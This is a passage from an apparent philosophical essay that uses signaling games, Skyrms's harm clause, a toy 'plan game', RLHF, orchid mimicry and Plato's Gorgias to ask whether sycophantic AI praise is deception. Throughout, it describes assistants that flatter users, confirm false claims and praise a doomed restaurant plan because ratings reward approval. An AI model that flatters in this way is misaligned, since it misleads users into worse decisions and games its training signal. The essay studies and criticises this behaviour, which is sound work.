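# Sycophantic AI answers and the receiver's payoff: stated preferences or interests

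## Signaling games, the harm clause and a flattering assistant

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate or warranted. A sycophantic assistant might agree with a user's mistake or praise a bad idea. Such answers resemble deception, but it is hard to say whether they are deceptive, because deception is usually defined by the deceiver's intent and there is no agreement on whether language models have intentions.

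Philosophers and biologists study deception with signaling games, small mathematical models in which a sender who knows the state of the world sends a signal to a receiver, who then acts. On one influential definition, a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver, benefits the sender and leaves the receiver worse off. The last condition, the harm clause, is hard to apply to a flattering assistant, because the person it misleads often likes the answer and rewards it. Whether that person is worse off depends on whether the receiver's payoff represents what they say they want, what is good for them, or what they would want if they knew the facts.

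### How a signaling game works

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signaling games in 1969 to show how signals could get their meaning by convention. Brian Skyrms describes the basic version in *Signals* (2008). The state of the world is random. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver observes the signal, but not the state, and chooses an act. Each player then gets a payoff, a number that depends on the state and the act. In Lewis's games, both players get the same payoff and each state has exactly one correct act, so neither player has a reason to mislead the other.

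The signals have no built-in meaning. What a signal conveys depends on when senders send it, and the model expresses this with probabilities. Before the signal arrives, each state has a prior probability from the receiver's standpoint. Afterwards it has a posterior probability, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) / P(signal)

Suppose two states are equally likely at the start, and senders send a certain signal twice as often in the first state as in the second. A receiver who gets that signal should then treat the first state as twice as likely as the second. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, notes that when Skyrms writes of signals changing probabilities, he means only that the probability of a state given the signal differs from its probability without it. This doesn't require the receiver to have beliefs or the sender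 to have plans. Skyrms wanted a framework that would cover bacteria as well as people, and it covers a language model in the same way.

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez gives the sender and the receiver separate payoff tables, so their interests can match, clash or partly overlap. He also notes that the standard tables assign a payoff to each pair of state and act, while related models assign one to each triple of state, message and act. A model of users who rate an assistant's answers needs the triple, because people rate what the assistant wrote as well as what came of it.

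The mathematics does not determine what a payoff measures. Lewis's players are rational agents whose payoffs express their preferences. In Skyrms's evolutionary versions, payoffs set how fast a strategy spreads through a population by reproduction or imitation. The difference doesn't matter for a firefly, which has no stated wishes that could conflict with its chances of survival.

### Skyrms's definition of deception

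On the traditional philosophical definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Peter Lewis (not the Lewis who invented signaling games) argue that this is too narrow for two reasons. First, a signal can shift someone's probabilities without producing an outright belief, as when a big bet in poker creates just enough doubt to make the opponent fold. Second, many animals mislead others without intending them to believe anything. For example, females of one firefly genus imitate the mating signal of another and eat the males that respond.

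Skyrms's definition, in his finished 2010 book, has neither requirement. As Fallis and Lewis quote it, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the state that holds or raises the probability of one that does not. Misinformation counts as deception when senders send it systematically and it "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver", and the second half of that phrase is the harm clause.

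Fallis and Lewis read Skyrms as measuring benefit and expense by comparing each player's payoff with what that player would have got if the receiver had known the true state for certain. They illustrate this with one of his games, adding a story about a simple animal species. The females are of three equally common types, and a female signals her type to a male, who chooses where to mate. In each cell, the female's payoff comes first and the male's second.

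| Type of female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females all send one signal, and aquatic females send another. A male who gets the first signal thinks the female is equally likely to be terrestrial or amphibious. His best choice is the beach, which is worth 8 to him. If she is amphibious, she gets 10 and he gets 8. If he had known her type, she would have got 2 and he would have got 10. The signal also raised the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2, even though she is not, so she has deceived him on Skyrms's definition.

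The male loses only relative to what he would get with full knowledge. With no signals, he would do best to choose the water every time, for an expected payoff of 6.7. The females' two signals raise his average to about 8.7. Signaling can therefore come at a receiver's expense, in Skyrms's sense, and still leave the receiver better off than with no signals.

According to Fallis and Lewis, Skyrms said one could argue over whether to include the harm clause, but added, "I do not think that much hangs on the choice." Other researchers on animal signaling disagree about whether to include it. Hauser's 1997 definition requires harm to the receiver, while Searcy and Nowicki's 2005 definition does not. Fallis and Lewis would leave the clause out, partly because people tell white lies for one another's good. The choice makes little difference for fireflies, because a male that flies towards a false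 mating signal is eaten, and that harm is clear without a theory of welfare.

### When a signal misleads

Fallis and Lewis accept the outline of Skyrms's view but reject his test for misinformation. Their main counterexample is a shell game. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you lift one. You lift the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities for the ball's location shift from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and your probability that the ball is under it has gone up, so on Skyrms's test you have received misinformation. But you have learned that the ball is not under the third cup.

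The male undergoes exactly the same shift when an amphibious female sends her signal. Fallis and Lewis conclude that she has not misled him, and so has not deceived him. Godfrey-Smith had already reached the same conclusion about this game for a different reason, which is that the female's assertion is true, though weaker than what she knows.

With three or more states, Skyrms's test can also, oddly, count both a signal and its reversal as misleading. Suppose three states are equally likely and the first is the true one. A signal that raises the probability of the first two to 2/5 each and lowers the third to 1/5 counts as misleading because it makes the second state, which is false, more probable. A further signal that restores the original probabilities also counts as misleading because it makes the third state, also false, more probable.

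Fallis and Lewis replace the test with a simpler one: a signal misleads if and only if it makes the receiver's probabilities, taken as a whole, less accurate. This requires a measure of inaccuracy, and specialists have not settled on one. The choice of measure does not matter when there are only two states, because lowering the probability of the true state raises the probability of the false one, and this increases inaccuracy on every proposed measure.

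Their second complaint is about what counts as a benefit to the sender. The requirement that the sender benefit is meant to separate deception from accident, since the benefit would keep a misleading signal in use. They construct a two-state game in which a signal moves the receiver's probability for the false state from 1/2 to 2/3, and the sender gets 4 where full disclosure would have brought 0. This meets all of Skyrms's conditions, yet the sender could have got 12 from another signal that misleads nobody. In that state the misleading signal brings less than the sender's average of 4.5. The signal would therefore die out in a process where signals with higher payoffs become more common, and it might be only a mistake.

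*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an online essay on sender-receiver games, helps clarify this requirement. It treats a reward in these games as something that makes a behaviour more frequent, whether or not a mind enjoys the reward. That is a fair description of how developers train an AI assistant.

### Sycophancy and the reward for approval

The simplest sycophantic answers concern facts. A user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for confirmation. The assistant agrees, though it would have answered Canberra if the question had been neutral. Other cases involve personal advice. Someone with no savings and no lease plans to leave a steady job next week to open a restaurant, and asks what the assistant thinks. It praises the courage of the decision and doesn't mention the savings or the lease. Every sentence in that reply may be true, but it can still lead the user to think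 the plan is better than it is.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects several definitions of sycophancy. The earliest, by Ajeya Cotra in 2021, describes sycophants as people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term, regardless of the long-term consequences. Perez and colleagues observed in 2022 that language models repeat back a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues then gave the definition that has become popular, in which the model favours answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Newer work looks beyond beliefs. The ELEPHANT benchmark, described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), measures excessive validation of users' desired self-image. Cotra's definition is the loosest, but it comes closest to the problem of the receiver's payoff because it contrasts what pleases a person now with what happens to them later.

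The accuracy test suits some of these cases better than others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between factual sycophancy, in which a model goes from correcting a verifiably wrong claim to validating it, and opinion sycophancy, in which it gives up a neutral position and endorses the user's opinion as its own. If the opinion is a matter of taste, there may be no state of the world for the user to be wrong about, in which case a signaling game cannot represent what is objectionable in the answer. The test suits advice about a restaurant plan better, because the plan is either sound or unsound even if nobody can check at the time.

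Harm to the user has an uncertain place in this literature, much as it has in the literature on animals. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) considers how severe an answer's consequences are, but only to classify answers that already meet its conditions for sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways in which researchers measure sycophancy and objected that the research does not evaluate how people perceive the answers. Measuring only the model's behaviour does not show whether the user liked the answer or how the user fared afterwards.

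What users like does affect the training. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People called raters compare or score several candidate answers to the same prompt. Developers use these ratings to train a separate reward model, which predicts how highly people will rate an answer. They then adjust the assistant over many rounds to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The assistant becomes more accurate if raters like accurate answers, and more agreeable if they also like agreement and praise. The procedure relies entirely on the raters' judgement to distinguish the two. In the terms of a signaling game, the sender's payoff is the receiver's approval, meaning the rating or choice the receiver gives to a particular answer.

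### A user with a plan

In a small game that combines these pieces, a user has a plan that is equally likely to be sound or flawed. The user shows it to an AI assistant, gets either praise or criticism, rates the answer immediately, and then either launches the plan unchanged or revises it first. Half of all assistants are honest, so they praise sound plans and criticise flawed ones. The other half are flatterers and praise every plan. The user knows these proportions but not which kind of assistant is answering.

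The user's welfare, meaning how well things go for the user, depends on the plan and the act.

| | Launch | Revise |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 10 | 6 |
| Flawed plan | 0 | 7 |

Approval depends only on the answer. The user rates praise 9 and criticism 4. The assistant's payoff equals this rating, as in a simplified version of RLHF where the user is also the rater.

Without an assistant, the user would compare the two acts at even odds. Launching has an expected welfare of 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5, and revising has 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 7 = 6.5, so the user would revise.

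If the assistant criticises the plan, the user can infer that the plan is flawed, because only honest assistants criticise, and they criticise only flawed plans. The user then revises it and gets a payoff of 7.

Praise takes a little more work. A sound plan gets praise from every assistant, so the probability of praise given a sound plan is 1. A flawed plan gets praise only from the flatterers, so there the probability is 1/2. The overall probability of praise is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and Bayes' rule gives

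P(sound | praise) = (1 × 1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3

Launching now has an expected welfare of 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0 = 6.7, against 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 7 = 6.3 for revising, so the user launches. The choice is close, since launching is better only when the probability of a sound plan exceeds 7/11, or about 0.64. Still, acting on the praise is the best response given what the user can know, so the user is not being gullible.

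When a flatterer praises a flawed plan, the user's probability that the plan is flawed falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Because there are only two states, the user's probabilities have become less accurate on any measure. One such measure, which Godfrey-Smith works out from Skyrms's own mathematics, defines the distance from the truth as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the actual state. On this measure, the praise moves the user from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits from the truth. The same praise for a sound plan would have brought the user closer to the truth, and praise can mislead about a flawed plan only because it usually informs.

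Admittedly, the praise misleads nobody if the game's states include the kind of assistant as well as the quality of the plan. There are then four equally likely combinations and, as in the shell game, praise rules out just one, a flawed plan with an honest assistant. Each of the other three, including the true one (a flawed plan with a flatterer), rises in probability from 1/4 to 1/3.

A comment under *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* considers a similar case, a population of 49% good and truthful people, 49% evil and truthful people, and 2% evil liars. When a stranger from this population claims to be good, the probability that the stranger is an evil liar rises from 2% to about 4%, but the probability that the stranger is good rises from 49% to about 96%. The commenter argues that the second change is often the one that matters to someone choosing friends. The same reply applies to the plan.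 The user's welfare depends on whether the plan is sound, not on who praised it, so the user's accuracy should be scored on whether the plan is sound or flawed.

The assistant gains by praising the flawed plan, since it gets 9 for praise and would have got 4 for criticism. This comparison slightly adjusts Skyrms's baseline. Approval depends on the answer rather than the act, so the right comparison is with the answer that would have revealed the flaw. The gain is also not accidental, whereas the worry about Fallis and Lewis's own two-state game was that the gain there might be. No available answer earns more than 9, and the average approval among assistants facing a flawed plan is 6.5. Any process that favours better-rated answers will therefore make praise more common, until every assistant flatters and praise carries no information.

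That leaves the harm clause. Because the assistant praised the flawed plan, the user's approval is 9 instead of 4, and their welfare is 0 instead of 7.

The averages show the same split. If all assistants were honest, users with sound plans would launch them for a welfare of 10, and users with flawed plans would revise them for 7, an average of 8.5. Approval would average 6.5, with 9 for sound plans and 4 for flawed ones. In the mixed population, nothing changes for sound plans. Half the users with flawed plans get criticism, with a welfare of 7 and an approval of 4, and the other half get praise, with a welfare of 0 and an approval of 9. The second row below gives the averages across sound and flawed plans.

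| Assistants | Average welfare | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Half honest, half flatterers | 6.75 | 7.75 |

A developer who looked only at ratings would prefer the mixed population, but following the users for a year would show that a quarter of them had launched flawed plans. With honest assistants, none would have. As a group, the users are barely better off than if they had asked nobody, which would have given them a payoff of 6.5.

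The numbers are invented, and they build in a difference between approval and welfare. They also describe a user who launches the plan because its expected welfare is higher, but gives the answer a 9 because praise is pleasant to read. Real users may well be like that. But a signaling game has only one table of payoffs for the receiver, and Skyrms's definition takes the receiver's expense from that table, so whether the flatterer's praise of a flawed plan is deception depends on which quantity counts as the receiver's payoff. If it is welfare, the praise is deception, but if it is approval, the harm clause fails and the praise is not deception, although it misleads the user just as much and gives the assistant the same payoff.

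## The case for counting what the receiver says it wants

The user in the plan game rates flattering praise at 9 and honest criticism at 4. The most direct way to set the receiver's payoffs is to use those ratings unchanged. A payoff should reflect what the receiver wants, and the receiver is usually the best source on that, so praise that the user rates as good counts as good for the user.

### Payoffs as preferences

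Ordinary game theory gives this view some support. *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2017) describes utilities as indices that represent preferences. The payoffs in a game are utilities, so a higher payoff just means that the player prefers that outcome. On this reading, a player cannot get a higher payoff from something it likes less, and it is contradictory to say that the user preferred the praise but got a lower payoff from it.

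The game theorist Ken Binmore holds a stricter version, known as revealed preference. According to Lehtinen's *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (2011), Binmore defines the payoff of B as larger than that of A if the player chooses B when A is available. To fill in a payoff table, the modeller asks what each player would choose if they already knew what the other had done. Binmore concludes that it is nonsense to say players choose an option because its payoff is higher, since the modeller wrote the higher number only because the players would choose that option.

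Payoffs can also cover more than money or success. *Philosophy of Game Theory* includes winning and feeling guilty among the consequences that players may care about. Binmore wants modellers to put everything that motivates a player into the payoffs before they analyse the game, so that nobody can add a new motive halfway through, and Lehtinen agrees. The welfare table in the plan game leaves out users' enjoyment of praise. A modeller who knows about that enjoyment and omits it has modelled players whose preferences differ from those of the real users.

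Lehtinen rejects the revealed-preference part, for a reason that matters for ratings. Players in a game choose between strategies, whose results depend on the other player, and rarely between the outcomes themselves. In one of his examples, the first player goes left or right. After left, the second player picks between outcomes worth 2 and 0 to the first player, and after right, between outcomes worth 3 and 0. The second player's own payoffs favour the 2 after left and the 0 after right, so the first player goes left and gets 2, despite liking the outcome worth 3 best. Anyone who inferred the first player's preferences from that move would rank the 2 above the 3. Lehtinen concludes that payoffs represent preferences, and that choices made in the game cannot define them.

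Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe a wider version of this disagreement. Behaviourists treat preferences as constructs that redescribe what people do. Mentalists, including Dietrich and List, treat them as real phenomena that nobody observes directly, much like electrons. A behaviourist may therefore see a user's ratings and choices as all there is to the user's preference, while a mentalist sees them as possibly misleading evidence of it.

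The user's rating of 9 is weak evidence in any case, because the user gives it without knowing whether the plan is flawed. The user has therefore never chosen between being praised and then failing, and being criticised and then getting by. Binmore's procedure uses choices between known outcomes, so even on his account the rating doesn't show which of the two the user prefers.

### Why users return, and who may overrule them

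Payoffs are also supposed to explain behaviour. A receiver who is worse off for heeding a signal should eventually ignore it, so receivers who keep listening are presumably getting something from it. In the plan game, once flattery has spread to every assistant, praise carries no information, so the user revises the plan for an expected welfare of 6.5, as they would have without asking. If asking also requires a subscription fee or five minutes of typing, it leaves the user worse off. If people kept using these assistants anyway, a payoff of 9 for praise could explain it, but the welfare payoffs could not.

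The argument is weaker in the mixed population, where half the assistants flatter. Users there average 6.75, so they gain a little from asking even on the welfare table. Martínez (2015), in *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, presents games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information. Users who keep using an assistant that sometimes misleads them may do so because they find the rest of what it tells them useful.

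It is also unclear how closely people's use of an assistant follows their approval of it. Naveed and Fain (2026, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*) found that people were less satisfied with an assistant instructed to put accuracy first, but exchanged about as many messages with it as others did with more agreeable assistants. The conversations were short and each participant used only one assistant, so the result is weak evidence about which assistant people would return to.

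There is also a moral argument for this view. If the user's payoff isn't what the user says it is, someone else has to decide what it is, and it isn't obvious who has the standing to do that for an adult. In *Rational Decisions*, Binmore (2009) defends a compatible position on rationality that goes back to David Hume: people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to determine what they should want. Hume claimed that he would not be irrational even if he preferred the destruction of the universe to scratching his finger. Binmore sees no benefit in definitions of rationality that let their proponents call other people's ethics irrational.

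In the plan game, the modeller chose to give launching a flawed plan a 0 in the welfare table, but someone who opens a restaurant with no savings may care more about having tried than about the money. Outsiders can misjudge real users too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes one person's frustration with a model that refused to help them role-play coming out to a transphobic parent. Whoever built in that caution presumably thought it was good for users.

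However, Hume's argument protects a person's ends, and false praise mostly affects their beliefs. The restaurant owner wants the restaurant to survive, and the praise misleads them about whether it will. An assistant that mentions the missing lease corrects that belief and leaves the decision to them. Binmore himself insists that people should keep their beliefs separate from their preferences. One of his examples is a fox who judges that the grapes within reach must be ripe because he likes ripe grapes. A user who thinks a plan is good because they want it to be makes the same mistake, and a flatterer encourages it. So respect for an adult's wishes is a reason not to overrule what the user wants from the restaurant, but only a weak reason to treat their rating of the praise as decisive.

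### Flattery as cooperation

Suppose, though, that we accept this view in full and treat the user's payoff as the rating itself. Praise of a flawed plan then does not satisfy the harm clause, because the user gains as much from it as the assistant does. The game contains no conflict, because the two players' payoffs are equal in every case, as in Lewis's original games. The honest assistant is now the one that leaves the user worse off, by 5 points, when it criticises the flawed plan.

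Martínez argues that signals Skyrms would call deceptive can be part of a cooperative arrangement, but his argument concerns a different kind of case. He treats the two players' strategies together as a channel from states to acts, and measures how far each player falls short of their best payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. In Skyrms's mating game, no channel gives both players their best payoff. One compromise, halfway between the females' best channel and the males' best channel, leaves females 0.267 short on average and males 0.067.

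Even this compromise can involve deception on Skyrms's definition. In Martínez's version, 70% of terrestrial females and 30% of amphibious females send the same signal. When a male gets it from an amphibious female, his probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 0.3. He then goes to the beach, which suits her better than the water he would have chosen had he known her type. Martínez finds it awkward to call this manipulation when the whole arrangement is so fair to both sides.

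But the players in his game need information to do well. So do the players in the simple Lewis game with three equally likely states, who need at least log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits to get everything right. With approval as the payoff, both players do as well as they can when the assistant praises every plan and the praise carries no information. If this is cooperation, it doesn't require communication, which is a strange result for a model of communication.

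### When approval is the whole payoff

The strange result comes from attaching the payoff to the message. The plan game has eight triples of state, message and act, and if approval is the whole payoff they take only two values:

u(state, praise, act) = 9

u(state, criticism, act) = 4

Once the praise has arrived, the user gets 9 from either launching or revising, whether or not the plan is sound. The user can still work out that the plan has a 2/3 chance of being sound, but launching, revising and tossing a coin to decide are equally good replies whatever that chance is.

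This is a serious drawback. The original game predicted that the user would launch after praise, which is why it mattered that the assistant praised a flawed plan. Without that prediction, the model may explain why users return to a flatterer, but not what they do with its advice. The model also makes it hard to see why anyone would bring a plan to an assistant rather than just ask for compliments.

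The obvious remedy is to let both quantities count. If approval has a weight w between 0 and 1, the payoff becomes

u(state, message, act) = w × approval(message) + (1 − w) × welfare(state, act)

The user chooses an act after the message arrives, when the approval term is already fixed. So for any w below 1, the user decides as before and launches if the probability that the plan is sound is above 7/11.

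The harm clause now depends on w. A user who launches a flawed plan after praise gets 9w, while criticism would have brought 4w + 7(1 − w), or 7 − 3w. The praise therefore leaves the user worse off when w is below 7/12, or about 0.58. Two users with weights of 0.5 and 0.7 might both rate the praise 9 and launch their plans, but on Skyrms's definition the flatterer deceives only the user with the weight of 0.5. The assistant cannot tell from the rating or the launch which kind of user it is dealing with.

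### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

In the weighted payoff, praise is still pleasant whatever it means. Real praise is probably pleasant largely because of what it leads people to believe, and economists have models in which beliefs matter to people directly. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility theory to people who feel anticipation before they learn the outcome. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, then asked how much a policy maker should tell an ill-informed citizen whose beliefs affect their utility, which is much the same question a doctor with bad news faces.

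The plan game can borrow this idea. Suppose the user enjoys thinking that the plan is sound, and that this pleasure is worth 10 times the probability the user gives it. The payoff is then

u = w × 10 × P(sound | message) + (1 − w) × welfare(state, act)

In the mixed population, praise raises the probability to 2/3, which gives a pleasure of 6.7, while criticism lowers both to 0. The message determines the pleasure before the user acts, so the user still chooses based on welfare and the model's prediction doesn't change. Praising a flawed plan leaves the user worse off if w is below about 0.51.

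The two versions give different results when flattery becomes common. If praise is always worth 9, more praise always means more approval. But if the pleasure comes from belief, praise adds nothing for a user who knows that every assistant praises everything, and the pleasure stays at 10 × 1/2 = 5.

The average pleasure is 5 no matter how many assistants flatter. With honest assistants, half the users get 10 and half get 0. In the mixed population, three quarters get 6.7 and a quarter get 0. Flatterers make the owners of flawed plans happier and the owners of sound ones less happy, because praise now means less. The average stays the same because the probabilities of users who update correctly always average out to the prior. But flattery would raise the average if users underestimated how common it was, or if losing their last bit of hope hurt them more than an equal gain in confidence pleased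 them.

Belief-dependent payoffs therefore fix the model, but the view loses some of its original support. Caplin and Leahy show that a utility function with standard revealed-preference foundations cannot answer their question about the policy maker. The plan game suggests one difficulty, which is that a user's choice can show whether they prefer false confidence to the truth only if someone offers them both. Nobody can accurately describe an offer of false confidence in a flawed plan without revealing that the plan is flawed. The user can still say what they would want for future plans, but that evidence is a report rather than a choice between outcomes.

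### What people ask for and what they rate highly

"Stated preference" covers both people's general reports of how they want an assistant to behave and their ratings of particular answers.

For the general kind, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 answers to an open question in PRISM, an existing survey of English-speaking online workers from 75 countries. The question asked people to imagine telling an AI model how to behave, and to describe in two to five sentences what they did and didn't want from it. A researcher coded the answers for the values they expressed. Truthfulness appeared in 49%, and the next most common category, which combined helpfulness, friendship and love, appeared in 23%. Nobody asked for less truthfulness, and 18% objected to AI that was biased or tried to influence them.

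These figures are rough. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as "top of mind" preferences, so a person who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. A second coder worked through a tenth of the answers and agreed only moderately with the first. People also meant different things by truth. Some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and others wanted unpopular views without political correctness. A few asked for something closer to flattery. One wanted an assistant that would "validate why I may feel certain ways", and another thought "a false compassion would go a long way".

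Ratings of particular answers can point the other way. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the survey's conversations with AI models. Twelve contained factual claims, nine of those had at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are weak evidence, but other conversations in the sample show how much a choice depends on what the user already knows or believes. An expert on Italian comics kept testing a model until they caught it making things up. Someone who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda.

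Naveed and Fain cite the survey as evidence that people value truthfulness in general, and contrast it with the low ratings their accuracy-first assistant received. They add that their participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers, and that the assistant's manner, not just its disagreement, may have lowered its ratings.

One person can hold both preferences without inconsistency. A user who wants the truth will rate false praise highly if they think it is true. In the plan game's mixed population, praise is accurate two times out of three.

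If the receiver's payoff is to represent what the receiver says it wants, the user's general preference is a better measure than their rating of a particular answer. The user gives a rating after the answer has already affected their beliefs, so if the answer misled them, the rating reflects the mistake. Using that rating to test for harm treats a successful deception as evidence that it did no harm. A general preference avoids this problem because the user states it before seeing the answer.

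Binmore's distinction between instrumental and intrinsic preferences supports the same choice. A preference is instrumental if it is useful to ask why the person has it, and intrinsic if nothing relevant that might happen would change it. A user who likes the praise because they think it means the plan is good has an instrumental preference, which would disappear if they learned about the flaw. Binmore thinks welfare economics should try to satisfy intrinsic preferences, because a reform that everyone favours is not much help if its effects reverse their preferences. The anti-paternalist argument also favours the general request, because a developer who knows that users have asked for the truth but still trains the assistant on their ratings is overruling them.

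A user's general preference for truthfulness doesn't show how much friendliness they would give up for a little more accuracy. People also attach conditions to it, such as "unless otherwise asked", and some may state it because it sounds respectable. Ratings are still useful evidence where users can judge the answer directly, as with its tone or clarity.

Counting the general preference reverses the verdict on the flawed plan when the user has asked for the truth. False praise leaves that user worse off by their own standard, so it meets the harm clause and is deception. The same praise may not be deception if the user has asked for validation and knows what they are getting.

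How much harm the praise does depends on why the user wanted the truth. If they want it for its own sake, every misleading answer harms them, so any answer that meets the condition that the signal misleads also meets the harm clause. But some people in the survey described AI as a tool or "a much better search engine". They presumably want accurate answers to help them do something else, and whether a misleading answer harms them depends on how that turns out.

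## The case for counting the receiver's interests

The alternative is to base the user's payoff on how things turn out, whatever the user thinks of the answer. Under this rule, a user who launches a flawed plan gets 0, even if they rated the praise for it 9. The strongest support for this view comes from biology, as does the harm clause. Biologists do not measure a signal's value to an animal by how much it attracts the animal.

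### Fitness as the payoff

Biologists define deception by the organism's interests rather than its intentions. They usually measure benefit and harm in fitness, as Artiga and Paternotte (2017) explain in *Deception*. In *Altruistic Deception*, Birch (2019) reads the harm condition in Maynard Smith and Harper's influential definition as a loss of viability or fecundity, which means the receiver becomes less likely to survive or has fewer offspring.

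Birch also explains why so many definitions include the condition. The fork-tailed drongo, a bird, gives alarm calls that scare meerkats away from their food, and then steals it. Biologists want to call this deceptive without first showing that the call means something false. The natural way to do so is to look at the call's effect on the meerkat, since an observer can see that the meerkat has lost its meal without knowing what it believes or wants.

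The mathematics also separates what attracts a receiver from what benefits it. Artiga and Paternotte write the receiver's strategy, R, as a function from signals to acts, and its payoff, π, as a function of the state and the act. In their reconstruction of Skyrms's definition, a signal m harms the receiver in state q if

π(q, R(m)) < π(q, best act in q)

An animal's attraction to a signal is part of the receiver's strategy, R, because it explains how the animal responds to the signal. If the signal leads the animal into danger, the attraction makes the strategy a bad one and adds nothing to the payoff. Payoffs can also depend on the signal itself, so a pleasant signal could have its own payoff. But if payoffs are fitness, someone would have to show that the pleasure affects survival or reproduction.

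### Orchids that attract male insects

Some orchids imitate the scent of female insects, and males carry pollen from flower to flower as they try to mate with them. Vereecken and Schiestl (2008), in *The evolution of imperfect floral mimicry*, studied one of these orchids, *Ophrys exaltata*, and the bee it imitates. The orchid's scent differs slightly from that of the local female bees, although one would expect natural selection to make the imitation as exact as possible. Male bees react more strongly to the orchid's scent than to that of the local females.

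Science News' *Better than a local lady* (2008) reports that males in all 15 populations the study covered preferred the scent of an orchid to that of a female bee, local or not. They also preferred females from elsewhere to local ones, which suggests a taste for novelty. When the researchers mixed the three main components of the females' scent in the orchid's proportions, the males found the mixture irresistible too. *Pollinator attraction in a sexually deceptive orchid by means of unconventional chemicals* (Ayasse, Schiestl and colleagues, 2003) had already reported *Ophrys* flowers that attracted males more than their own females did.

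If attraction were the payoff, the male would benefit more from the orchid than from a female of his own species, which is implausible because the flower cannot bear his offspring. However, these experiments measured only the males' preferences, not how much those preferences harmed them.

The evidence of harm to the pollinator comes from other species. *Orchid sexual deceit provokes ejaculation* (Gaskett, Winnick and Herberstein, 2008) reports that insects pollinating Australian tongue orchids often ejaculate on the flowers and waste large amounts of sperm. *Orchid sexual deceit affects pollinator sperm transfer* (Brunton Martin, O'Hanlon and Gaskett, 2020) measured this in one wasp species. Males averaged about 50,000 sperm cells and released about 10% of their stock in a single encounter. Those that had mated with an orchid had significantly less sperm than those that had not. This is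 still indirect evidence of lost fitness, since the waste matters only if a male runs short when he meets a female.

The orchid can also harm insects it never misled. In *How an orchid harms its pollinator*, Wong and Schiestl studied a wasp whose males cannot tell the orchid's scent from a female's, but learn to avoid places where the orchids grow. Females near orchids attracted fewer males than females with no orchids nearby, and none of those males tried to mate.

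So the full case, in which a male prefers the flower and has fewer offspring as a result, combines findings from different species. But the distinction it illustrates doesn't depend on those findings. If the bees turned out to lose nothing, a biologist would conclude that the orchid is harmless because it doesn't reduce their offspring, rather than because they like the flower.

The orchids also suggest why a receiver might like a signal that is bad for it. According to *Multimodal Plant–Animal Communication*, a review of signaling between plants and animals, deceptive flowers exploit sensory preferences animals already had. A male's attraction to a female's scent usually leads him to a female. People may like praise for a similar reason, if praise usually comes from someone who has noticed real success.

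### Plato's cook and doctor

Plato made much the same distinction for people. In his *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates calls cookery a form of flattery because it "aims at the pleasant and ignores the best", while medicine aims at health. The cook poses as a doctor and claims to know which foods are good for the body. Socrates says the doctor would starve if the two had to compete before a jury of boys.

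Training an assistant on ratings resembles this contest. The raters judge an answer when they read it, as the boys judge the food when they taste it, before it can affect their health. Plato adds that a doctor has studied the patient and can explain the treatment, while a cook pursues pleasure without having studied even that. In the plan game, a flatterer can likewise earn its 9 without knowing anything about restaurants.

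Socrates objects to the disguise as well as the pleasure. A cook who offers dinner as dinner misleads nobody, but the user in the plan game asked for an assessment and received a compliment disguised as one.

On this view, the flatterer's praise of a flawed plan is deception because it meets the harm clause. The praise leads the user to launch the plan instead of revising it, which lowers their welfare by 7 units. The loss is also 7 units compared with having no assistant, because the user would then have revised the plan anyway.

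### What replaces fitness for a person

The comparison with boys assumes somebody knows what is good for the people being flattered. Doctors can at least agree that they are aiming at health. Biologists can measure payoffs by fitness, but that measure doesn't work for people, because someone who decides not to have children isn't worse off just for that reason. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into hedonist, desire-based and objective-list theories, a classification that Derek Parfit made standard in 1984. These theories differ on what, if anything, is wrong with a comforting falsehood.

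For a hedonist, a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in their life. A comforting falsehood is good for them while it comforts, and bad only if it leads to worse feelings later. It probably does for someone who loses their savings on a restaurant. But if the owner enjoys a year of hope, takes the failure lightly and soon finds another job, the praise may have made their life more pleasant than criticism would have. If it did, a hedonist could side with the flatterer and would have to change the numbers in the welfare table.

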